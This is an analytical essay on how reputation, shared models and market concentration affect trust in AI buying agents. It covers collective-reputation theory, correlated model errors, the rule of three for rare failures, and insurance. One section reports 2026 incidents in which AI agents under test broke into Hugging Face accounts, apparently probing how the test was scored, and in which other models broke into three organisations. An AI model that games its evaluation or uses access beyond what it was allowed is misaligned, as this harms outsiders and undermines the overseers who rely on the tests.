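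The threat also has to be believable. A large company might spend enough on coding tools to earn the provider $800 a quarter. In principle, the risk of losing that profit could deter the provider from taking a secret commission of about $110 on one of the company's box orders. But a company whose engineers depend on the coding tool probably wouldn't give it up over one overpriced order of boxes, and the provider would know that. The bakery could more easily carry out the threat, but it has much less business to withdraw.

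### Cheating only where nobody looks

The coding tool's own failures can also weaken the deterrent. In the example above, the bakery's trust in the buying agent alone, at a $10 fee, is worth about $327 to the provider. Skipping the bargaining once would cost the provider about $1.12 of that on average, so it would cheat to save $2. If the two products share one name under the strict rule, and the coding tool fails visibly in 5% of quarters despite the provider's efforts, the bakery's trust in both products is worth only $218, because the coding tool's bad luck will probably end that trust before long. Skipping the bargaining would then cost the provider just $0.71. If the coding tool never failed by bad luck, the cost would be $2.23, barely enough to keep the provider honest, and a hidden commission of 25 cents on top of the $2 saving would make it cheat.

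If customers never discover bad box deals, the provider can skip the bargaining without risking either product, so the coding tool's profit gives customers no protection. The combined threat in Cabral's model deters a provider from cheating on both products, but it is much weaker when the provider can cheat on just the product where cheating is hardest to see.

A provider may also let another company run its buying agent under the provider's name. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) studies brands whose quality depends on both a global company and local partners. Pooling the evidence from many markets gives the global company a stronger reason to do good work, but it also lets the local partners free-ride. A partner that ran the buying agent in one country could skip the bargaining and keep the savings, while others would bear most of the damage to the provider's name.

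### What good code shows about a buying agent

If a company's AI writes good code, that may be some evidence that its agent can bargain well. Both tasks need a model that can follow instructions and keep track of details, and one company's products often share a model. In Project Deal, Anthropic's more advanced model bargained better than its smallest one, though Liang and Xu found that general ability can be a poor guide to bargaining ability across providers.

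How much an owner can infer about a company's buying agent from its coding tools depends on how closely the two skills go together. Suppose half of all providers have good buying agents, but 70% of those with excellent coding tools do. Even an owner who is certain that the coding tools are excellent should then be only 70% confident that the agent is good. She could be certain only if all of a company's products had the same quality, as Cabral's 2000 model assumes. More broadly, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes it as a fallacy of composition to take strong performance on a narrow task as proof of competence at untested tasks.

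A provider's loyalty is separate from its ability. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of how students use a general-purpose agent, similarly distinguishes an agent's ability from its integrity, and notes that good output doesn't guarantee that an agent respects the limits its user has set. The buying agent is the only one of the bakery's three products that handles a seller's money. A box supplier has a reason to pay the provider to influence the agent, but no reason to pay it to influence the code of the bakery's website. A loyal provider and a disloyal one would therefore write equally good code. Under Bayes' rule, each success with the code multiplies the odds that the provider is loyal by 1, so no number of successes changes the owner's belief.

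Other products can provide evidence of loyalty if they tempt the provider in a similar way. A chat assistant that recommends products could favour companies that pay for it, and a coding tool could steer customers towards the provider's own hosting service. If outsiders checked those recommendations and found them fair, the owner would have some reason to trust the buying agent more, but hidden payments would give her a strong reason to distrust it, because a company willing to take them in one product would probably take them in another.

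### Ten good records that count as two

A provider with many products can point to many good records. They are weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause, such as a common model or a fluent style that pleases every reviewer. Suppose the owner treats each record as an estimate of how well the buying agent bargains. Let *s*² be the variance of each estimate's error, and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of:

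s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent records that would be as informative:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 records count as | 100 records count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors in a set of records have a correlation of r with each other, the records never count as more than 1 ÷ r independent records, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 records to 100 adds less than 0.2 of an independent record. A single price comparison adds one full independent record if it is as precise as each of the existing records and doesn't share their errors. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI products, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

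The formula also gives a rough correction to the earlier example, in which ten apparent successes raised the owner's confidence in her agent from 60% to 83%. If the successes came from ten of the provider's products and counted as only 1.8 successes, her confidence would rise only to about 65%, even if each success were as informative as one by the agent itself.

### How trust spreads between AI tasks

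People carry trust from one AI task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults an AI assistant for three tasks. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time for grammar checking, 60% for trip planning and 90% for questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

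For every 10 points higher a participant estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions at 85% would start the grammar task 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished at 45%, although the AI got most of the grammar wrong. Participants then corrected their estimates about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. Their estimates were the main influence on whether they let the AI answer.

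Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational, since accuracy in one task had no bearing on the next. But the participants could not have known this, and someone who believes that one model does all three tasks has some reason to carry over part of her trust. The slow correction is more worrying for buying agents, because these participants saw the right answer after every round, while the bakery's owner almost never sees the best price. Misplaced trust in her agent could therefore last for years.

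A bad experience with an AI on one task can also reduce people's reliance on it for another. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people who first wrote with an AI assistant in Spanish, its weaker language, relied on it less when they later wrote in English. But people can distinguish between tasks to some extent. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), an AI gave confident wrong answers to one kind of question, such as mathematics, but not to another, such as trivia, and users ended up trusting it to different degrees on the two.

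Distrust can also spread beyond a single company. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that one chatbot's immoral act led people to judge chatbots in general as less moral. Biswas and colleagues cite similar work by Richardson and colleagues, in which seeing one algorithm perform badly made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A provider might therefore lose customers over a rival's mistake.

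These experiments concern one assistant or AI in general, so they don't measure how much trust in a company's coding tool extends to a buying agent with the same brand name. Research on how people judge each other suggests that they may not judge competence and loyalty separately. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that people's ratings of others on three dimensions of trustworthiness were highly correlated, a halo effect in which a good impression on one dimension raises the ratings on the others. If customers judge companies in the same way, good code could lead them to trust a provider's honesty without evidence of it.

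Customers may also ask an AI model to choose an agent for them, and brand names could affect its choice. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial models scored blog posts, some with false labels about which AI model wrote them. Posts labelled Claude got higher scores and posts labelled Gemini got lower ones. The test couldn't show whether the models were reacting to the names' reputations or recognising their own writing.

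AI models also differ in how widely they spread blame. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), models worked in teams and could pay to check their teammates' work. After one failure, some models checked only the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. If models treat products as they treat teammates, a provider whose buying agent makes a bad box order could lose business for that agent alone or for its coding tool as well, depending on which model is used.

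## Companies that share a model share its reputation

The bakery's owner may not buy her agent from the company that developed its model. Smaller companies can rent a provider's model, add their own instructions and software, and sell the agent under their own names. If ten companies use the same model, a weakness in it appears in ten agents that look unrelated. A customer who hears that one of them overpaid may doubt the other nine, including any that bargain well.

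### How few providers there are

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) from the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition regulator. The regulator says a company needs three things to offer an agent: access to a generative model, good data and the computing power to run it.

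The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants at the end of that month, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. These shares add up to 84.4%, so the French regulator may have used the same data, and the two figures shouldn't count as separate evidence. The shares fit Sensor Tower's counts of monthly users (1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million) if all assistants together have about 2.4 billion, so they seem to measure how many people open each assistant in a month, and people who use two are counted twice. Measured by time spent, the three largest assistants had 89% in the first half of 2026, according to El Balad's *تراجع صادم.. حصة ChatGPT تهبط إلى أقل من 50%*.

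Competition authorities often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares. The three largest assistants alone contribute 3,026. Under the 2023 US guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

These figures describe general assistants, which people mostly use for things other than buying. The French regulator noted that agents able to complete a purchase were not yet available in France. The user counts also don't show which models builders choose, which matters more for shared reputations.

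The consultancy RBB Economics is less concerned in *Generative AI* (2026), a report for the technology trade association CCIA. It reports that prices are falling fast, market leaders keep losing their lead, and start-ups win most of the new revenue from applications, all of which fits effective competition. CCIA has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence doesn't contradict the French figure. A few providers can supply the models while many start-ups sell the applications, and the start-ups' reputations then depend on those of the few providers.

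### A bad record that newcomers inherit

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published in a journal in 1996) explains how a group's past affects its present members. Customers know only part of each member's record, so they also judge the member by how the group has behaved. The group's reputation wouldn't matter if customers knew every record perfectly, and no member would have a reason to protect it if they knew nothing about individual records.

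Suppose 100 builders sell buying agents that run on one model. Thirty always bargain properly, ten never do, and sixty do whatever pays best. Each quarter about ten leave, and newcomers with the same mix of behavior replace them. A customer who looks into a builder that has ever cheated has a one in five chance of finding out. She lets its agent buy for her only if she is at least 75% sure that it will bargain properly. Otherwise she just asks it for price suggestions. A builder earns $15 more per quarter when its agent buys than when it only suggests prices, and skipping the work saves the builder $2 in both cases.

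This market can settle in two ways. If the sixty builders behave, a customer can be 92% sure that a builder with no known offence won't cheat, so she lets its agent buy for her. The sixty keep behaving because cheating would save a builder $2 a quarter but cost it an average of $3 in each later quarter. If the sixty cheat, a clean record makes her only 34% sure, so she doesn't let any builder's agent buy for her. A clean record then earns a builder nothing, and the sixty have no reason to stop cheating.

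Suppose the market starts in the good state, but for a single quarter box suppliers offer huge commissions and all sixty builders accept. Their records are now spoiled, so they lose nothing more by cheating again, and they continue. Newcomers arrive with clean records, but customers can't tell them from older builders whose cheating was never discovered. Even if every newcomer behaved, customers would take more than ten quarters to reach 75% confidence. For a newcomer, cheating from the start is worth about $16 in today's money, while the trust it could earn by waiting is worth about $7, so it cheats. That prolongs customers' suspicion and leaves the next newcomers with the same choice, so the group keeps cheating long after the builders who took the commissions have gone.

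In this example, one quarter of strict enforcement wouldn't help either, because customers would still be suspicious afterward. Tirole doesn't claim that every group behaves this way. The pattern depends on customers not knowing how long each builder has been in business. A public register of starting dates would let honest newcomers show that they arrived after the scandal.

Tirole also considers groups whose customers can't identify the person responsible for bad work. A car buyer doesn't know who assembled her car, so only the manufacturer can punish careless work, by dismissing the worker. A model provider could also cut off builders that mistreat customers. It has some reason to, because a builder whose agents bargain for three rounds instead of ten buys less computing from it. But membership in a group with a bad reputation is worth less, so members are less afraid of losing it. Tirole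 concludes that a firm with a ruined reputation might recover only by dismissing everyone, including honest workers.

*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin 2009) models a group's reputation when the cost of good work drifts randomly. A group with a good reputation keeps up its standards at costs that would make a group with a bad one give up. Costs may have to fall a long way before the group with the bad reputation starts trying. In the example above, builders in a trusted group stay honest as long as cheating saves less than about $2.60 a quarter, but in a distrusted group they cheat to save even one cent. The cost of good work might rise because computing becomes more expensive or suppliers offer larger commissions.

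### When a shared record helps

Sharing a name can also give companies a stronger reason to do good work. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) gives the example of a limousine company with two drivers. The company can publish reviews with each driver's name, or without names so that the drivers share one record. Customers remember only the last two rides.

Suppose each driver has an even chance of being competent, a competent driver who makes an effort nearly always gives a good ride, and an incompetent one never does. If each driver works under his own name, one good ride proves he is competent. The next ride can't change that belief, so he has little reason to make an effort. If two drivers share a record, two good rides make a customer about 83% sure that her next driver is competent, while one good and one bad ride leave her at about 50%, so each driver still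 gains from another good ride. The disadvantage is that each can rely on the other to keep up the record.

Neeman and colleagues find that sharing a reputation works better for impatient companies, which care most about the next sale. If only competent companies can produce good results, it also works better when customers already expect most companies to be competent. They suggest that this is why German carmakers advertise their country, while firms from countries with weaker reputations build their own brands.

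This benefit is probably small for buying agents. It comes from stopping customers from becoming too sure of a company, and customers who discover only one in twenty bad deals are rarely that sure of any company. *Collective brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a more relevant advantage, which is that a shared name gives customers more past results to learn from, though it also invites free riding. If twenty builders used one model and customers discovered one in a hundred of each builder's failures, together they would see as many failures as a single builder's customers who discovered one in five. They would learn a lot about the model, but much less about the instructions any one builder had given it.

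Groups like this may not last. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) finds that a shared reputation can raise quality, but that groups tend to break up unless members compensate each other. The best builders gain the most by leaving the group, and the worst gain the most by staying.

### Builders that don't name their model

Like the limousine company, a builder can choose what to reveal. Suppose customers would pay $10 for an agent that runs on a well-regarded model and $6 for one that runs on a poorly regarded model. If they can't tell which is which and half the builders use each, they will pay $8. Builders with the better-regarded model gain $2 by naming it. Once they do, customers conclude that builders who don't name their model use the other one, and pay them only $6.

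Silence then helps builders with a weak model only if some builders with a good one also keep quiet. They may do so because a supplier who knows which model an agent uses can look for phrases that make the agent give in. They may also want to change models without alarming anyone, or to avoid blame for a scandal at their model's provider. The bakery's owner can't tell these reasons from a wish to hide a weak model.

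A customer who isn't told which model her agent uses can't draw on what other customers have learned about that model, and she won't know when the builder replaces it. The model's provider avoids blame when the model bargains badly under the builder's name, but it also gets no credit when the model does well. A builder that wants to keep its supplier private could tell only its customers or an independent auditor which model it uses, though with thousands of customers the secret probably wouldn't last.

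The owner may also have spread her risk less than she thinks. Suppose she splits her orders between two builders, and each model independently has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it overpay. If the builders use different models, the chance that both agents overpay is 1%. But if builders choose models in the same proportions as the public chooses assistants, two builders picked at random use the same model about 30% of the time. The chance that both agents overpay is then about 3.7%.

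### Different models with the same mistakes

Even that figure assumes different models fail independently. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

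If this holds for bargaining, a customer who switches providers might find the same weakness in the new one. She also couldn't rely on a second company's model to check the first one's deals, because it might approve the same bad price. But these were tests with known answers, and bargaining may differ. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the buyer's share of the profit varied widely from one company's models to another's.

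### Why customers need somewhere better to go

In Holmström's model, a company can lose its reason to make an effort once customers are sure how good it is. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) shows how competition can prevent this. When a firm has rivals, customers judge it only by whether it is better than they are. In Hörner's model, customers leave a firm after its first failure because rivals with perfect records are always available.

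Suppose half of all firms are good, good firms succeed 95% of the time and bad ones 60%, and a firm closes after its first failure. After ten purchases, 60% of the good firms and 0.6% of the bad ones are still open, so 99% of the survivors are good. But 40% of the good firms have closed through bad luck.

Hörner assumes that customers see the quality they receive and can leave freely. If they discover only one failure in twenty, 98% of the good firms and 82% of the bad ones are still open after ten purchases, and only 54% of the survivors are good. A rival's clean record is then weak evidence of its quality. Competition can still work with only two firms. In *Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2004), customers discipline each firm by switching to the other when quality falls too low.

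The earlier calculations assumed that a provider loses everything once a customer stops trusting it. If it keeps a share φ of the customer's value, the formulas become:

V = (π − ε) ÷ (1 − δ(ρ + (1 − ρ)φ))

ε ≤ δ(ρ − ρ')(1 − φ)V

The second is the condition for honesty. Keeping a share φ of a customer's value after she discovers a failure has the same effect as reducing the share of failures that customers discover by that proportion. A provider that keeps 80% therefore has no more reason to be honest than one that loses everything but is found out a fifth as often. The table assumes that effort costs $2 and that customers discover one failure in twenty.

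| Value kept after losing trust (φ) | Same effect as discovering | Least δ at a $10 fee | Lowest honest fee at δ = 0.976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% of failures | 0.937 | $5.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.967 | $7.80 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 0.987 | $16.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.993 | $29.84 |

At a $10 fee, the provider in the example cheats once φ is above about 0.64.

A provider that cheats the bakery might still keep part of the value of the bakery's business, because the bakery may come back. Suppose the bakery forgives the provider after every rival has disappointed it in turn. The provider then keeps about 45% of that value if there is one rival that never makes the effort, 21% if there are two such rivals, and only 9% if there is one honest rival. The quality of the rivals therefore matters as much as their number. In none of these cases does the provider keep enough to make cheating worthwhile.

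Shared models also reduce what a provider loses by cheating. If the bakery leaves the provider's own agent for a builder's agent that runs on the same model, the provider still earns money from it. Cheating would be profitable if the provider earned about $5 a quarter from the builder, compared with the $8 it made before. Revenue from the builder alone seems unlikely to reach that level for a $10 agent, but it adds to the other ways a provider can keep a customer's value.

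### Whether customers do leave

Users sometimes punish a provider. ChatGPT's market share fell from more than 50% in January 2026 to 46.4% in late May. During this period OpenAI made an agreement with the American defence department, and The Indian Express reports that uninstalls of the app rose at about that time. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow*, describes a boycott called QuitGPT, which claims millions of supporters, and notes that advertisements in ChatGPT also affected users' feelings about it.

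Over the same year, Claude's monthly users grew by 640% and ChatGPT's by 62%. These rates imply that ChatGPT added about 420 million users, roughly twice as many as Claude, so the boycott at most slowed ChatGPT's growth. The users who left were also reacting to public news, which an agent that quietly overpays for boxes wouldn't produce.

The steep price drops in CCIA's report help customers, but they may also weaken customers' threat to leave, because providers have less profit to lose.

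### The case for a few large names

Concentration also helps customers who rely on reputation. Customers who distrust one AI company may come to distrust them all, and a large company bears more of that damage. If a scandal drives a tenth of customers away from AI agents, a provider with 46% of the market bears almost half of the loss, while a builder with 0.1% bears a thousandth, so the provider has a much stronger reason to prevent scandals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses this problem for an "AI Three Mile Island", a disaster he names after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the companies it covers, to insure a few major developers against catastrophes and push them to take more care. He expects insurance to do much less about small risks,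 which would include an overpriced order of boxes.

A few large companies are also easier to watch than many small ones. A watchdog would need 1,851 purchases to compare the agents of three providers and 185,100 to compare those of 300 builders, at the 617 purchases per agent calculated earlier. Journalists, regulators and researchers can follow three companies closely, and their findings would interest hundreds of millions of users.

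Tests of three models would help a builder's customers judge how competent its agent is, because the model limits how well the agent can bargain. The tests would be almost no help in judging the agent's loyalty, since the builder can take a supplier's commission whichever model it uses.

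## Rare failures with large losses

A buying agent can do more harm in one order than in years of slightly poor ones. Suppose a criminal posing as a box supplier tricks a bakery's agent into revealing the bakery's bank login, and the bakery loses $50,000. If this happens once in 10,000 deals, customers lose an average of $5 a deal, twice the price gap between the two models in Project Deal. The owner would notice the theft at once, unlike an overpriced order, but until it happened she couldn't tell from her past deals whether her agent was dangerous or safe.

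### What a clean record rules out

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each deal, its chance of getting through *n* deals without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out a failure rate with 95% confidence if an agent with that rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3.0, so:

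p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

| Clean deals | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance that an agent that fails once in 10,000 deals gets this far |
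|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Ruling out the $5 risk therefore takes about 30,000 clean deals. A bakery that makes 100 purchases a year would need 300 years. Three hundred bakeries with the same agent could do it in one year, but the count starts again whenever the provider replaces the model. If a model lasts less than seven months on average, as in the earlier example, about 540 bakeries would have to take part and tell each other about any theft. A single theft would raise the required number of deals to about 47,400.

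The rule also requires independent deals with a constant chance of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Fraud breaks both conditions because a criminal who finds a message that tricks the agent can send it to every customer in the same week. Even 30,000 earlier deals without a failure are then weak evidence that the next ones will be safe.

Customers can also make the opposite mistake and treat the upper limit as an estimate. After 1,000 clean deals the limit is 0.3%, which on a $50,000 loss comes to $150 a deal, and an owner who budgeted for that would never use an agent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits can lead to bad decisions, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting ones. An owner who starts by thinking every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would estimate the cost at about $50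 a deal after 1,000 clean deals. Another common neutral assumption gives $25. If she starts instead from knowledge of similar agents equivalent to one failure in 10,000 deals, she gets $4.55. Her own clean record lowers that last estimate only from $5 to $4.55, so for rare disasters she has to rely mostly on evidence from elsewhere.

### Breakdowns and breakthroughs

Customers can learn about quality from rare failures or from rare successes, and the two give a firm opposite incentives. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm whose product is either good or bad, and only the firm knows which. Quality stays the same until a random shock makes the product obsolete, and the quality of its replacement depends on how much the firm is investing at the time. The firm's reputation is the probability customers assign to its product being good, and the price rises with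 reputation.

If only bad products break down, and one breakdown cuts a firm's reputation to zero, good quality protects the firm from that loss, so it is worth most to the firm with the highest reputation. If customers learn instead from breakthroughs, which only good products achieve and which raise reputation to 100%, good quality is worth most to a firm with a low reputation.

To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose a provider's value is proportional to its reputation, a fully trusted provider is worth $100 million, and the breakdown or breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening in a year.

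| Provider's reputation | Yearly value of good quality, breakdown news | Yearly value of good quality, breakthrough news |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9 million | $1 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $8 million |

If good quality costs $5 million a year, the trusted provider pays for it only when customers watch for breakdowns, and the doubted one only when they watch for breakthroughs. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn add up these gains over all future years and find the same pattern. With breakthrough news, a firm works to build its reputation, eases off after a success and then loses reputation. With breakdown news, each firm's reputation moves towards either 100% or zero. A firm stuck at zero has no reason to improve, because customers expect it not to and pay nothing. In some versions with less clear-cut news, a firm that has failed once tries hard because one more failure could ruin it, while a firm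 that fails repeatedly gives up. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn note that eBay sellers fit the breakdown case, because they collected bad ratings faster after the first one.

News about an AI provider can be a breakthrough, such as a record score on a difficult benchmark, or a breakdown, such as an emptied bank account. A little-known provider therefore has a strong reason to pursue records but only a weak reason to prevent thefts.

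Disasters can also be too rare to discipline anyone. In the breakdown version, a firm has a reason to invest only if:

λ ÷ (r + λ + μ) × μ(1 − c) ÷ r > c

Here *c* is the cost of investing as a share of a fully trusted firm's income, *r* is the interest rate, λ is the number of shocks a year and μ is the number of breakdowns a year that a bad product suffers. With a cost of 20%, an interest rate of 10% and two shocks a year, the condition holds if a bad product breaks down at least once every 38 years or so on average. If a careless agent causes one theft in 10,000 deals, a provider meets the condition once it handles about 270 deals a year. Any large company handles that many, but a builder with two bakeries as customers doesn't. The model also assumes that all customers hear of the theft and that careful providers never have one.

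A provider with few assets may also take too much risk. Suppose a safety test costs $100,000, and skipping it adds a 1% chance of doing customers $50 million of damage. A company with $50 million would lose $500,000 on average by skipping the test, so it runs the test. A start-up with $1 million can't lose more than it has, so skipping the test would cost it only $10,000 on average, and it skips the test. Trout lists this problem, which lawyers call judgment-proofness, among the main reasons companies take too little care.

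A struggling company may not want to make repairs either. In later work on firms close to leaving the market, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that a firm has a much weaker incentive to invest if it can't directly observe whether the investment has worked. If thefts happen once in 10,000 deals, a small provider that tries to fix the cause won't know for years whether it succeeded.

### How other markets have punished rare failures

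Passengers hear about every air crash, so aviation is a good test of what happens when a rare failure becomes public. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman's *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) found that American airlines lost about 1% of their stock-market value after a serious accident, much less than the accident cost society. Before the government deregulated fares in 1978, accidents barely reduced demand for the airline's flights. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) found that share prices fell only when the airline was at fault, which suggests that investors could tell carelessness from bad luck.

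The evidence on how much product recalls hurt companies is mixed. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) found that when companies recalled cars or drugs, their shareholders lost more than the direct cost of the recall. Rivals lost value too, much as a scandal at one AI company can hurt the others. But when George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988, they found little sign of a loss.

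Choosing a financial adviser is more like choosing an AI agent, because clients can't easily judge the service. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers who offended lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Anyone could look up these records for free, but Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms depend on customers who don't check.

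Credit rating agencies seldom learn how good their ratings of complex securities are until a crisis. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency whose reputation keeps it honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. Otherwise, it builds trust with honest ratings, then inflates them once its reputation is good enough. Complex products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, according to the US government's commission on the financial crisis, and 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A that year were later downgraded. Moody's revenue fell by 22% in 2008 but passed its 2007 level by 2011. Many investors' rules required a rating, and few other agencies could provide one.

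### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They reached four accounts, according to *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), and researchers thought a better defence could have stopped them. Hugging Face then asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

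At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later gave these incidents as its reason for raising its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

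Customers as a whole don't seem to have left either company. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. It was close to a billion in late July, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, and reached 1.2 billion in September or October, according to figures collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Revenue also grew:

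| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | 49% |
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17 billion | 47% |

OpenAI's figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026), and Anthropic's come from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The attack happened in the second week of the later quarter, so nearly all of that quarter's sales came after it.

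These numbers don't rule out harm from the incidents, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have grown without them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, and its sales surged. Comparing the two companies can't separate out the effect of the incidents, since both had them in the same weeks. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the previous quarter. The company estimated the effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only about 52%, so something else also slowed it. Anthropic was already much larger, which makes such rates hard to repeat, and the incidents may have contributed.

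The figures also differ in quality. Anthropic reported its revenue in a prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where a false statement can lead to lawsuits. OpenAI gave its figures to investors in a private presentation, and its finance chief confirmed them in an interview. The companies also count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't. According to Infobae, a source told Reuters that whether to count those sales explained why estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) went from about $70 billion to about $50 billion.

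A disappointing product may have hurt OpenAI more than the attack did. At the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on GPT-6.2, a new model that users liked less than GPT-6, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Users could judge the new model every day in their own work, but the attack had harmed hardly any of them.

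Hugging Face's loss also shows a limit of reputation as a deterrent. Customers punish a provider for what it does to them. When a provider's agents harm an outsider, the outsider has little business to withdraw, and the provider's customers may have been served well.

These security failures happened during tests and are poor evidence about whether a buying agent gets good prices. They are relevant to the risk of a disaster, because an agent that breaks out of a test might also ignore a spending limit. Companies that handle payments may react before customers do. In November, JPMorgan Chase began blocking AI agents from shopping with credit cards that its customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

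### Making someone pay for the loss

A customer who can't estimate the chance of a disaster can still ask who pays if it happens. If courts made the provider pay $50,000 for every theft, it would gain from any precaution that prevented the thefts and cost less than $5 a deal. If only half of the victims won their cases, it would spend at most $2.50 a deal, unless the courts doubled the damages. The customer wouldn't need to know the failure rate in either case. But liability does little to restrain the start-up with $1 million, because it can't pay.

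Insurance solves that problem if the insurer can pay, but a provider with full cover has less reason to be careful. Trout describes how insurers counter this by leaving part of each loss with the insured company, setting premiums by risk, inspecting, refusing bad risks and rejecting claims from companies that broke the terms. He also reports that critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, or whose safety checks became a formality. He expects insurers to do the most good where the market gives companies too little reason to take care. Accidents that harm outsiders, as at Hugging Face, are an example.

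Customers can use an insurer's price to estimate the risk of a large loss. If an insurer will cover a $50,000 loss for $1 a deal, it presumably expects fewer than one such loss in 50,000 deals. The rule of three applies to insurers too, so their price for a new model rests mostly on judgement. But an insurer that covers several providers will hear of thefts that no single customer would.

### American Express's cover for agent errors

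American Express announced a guarantee of this kind in April 2026, promising that "in the future" it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. According to the company's page *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered with American Express and must send it the purchase instruction that the cardholder approved. If the purchase departs from that instruction, the guarantee covers the full price and other reasonable charges, but only after the cardholder has tried, where possible, to return the goods.

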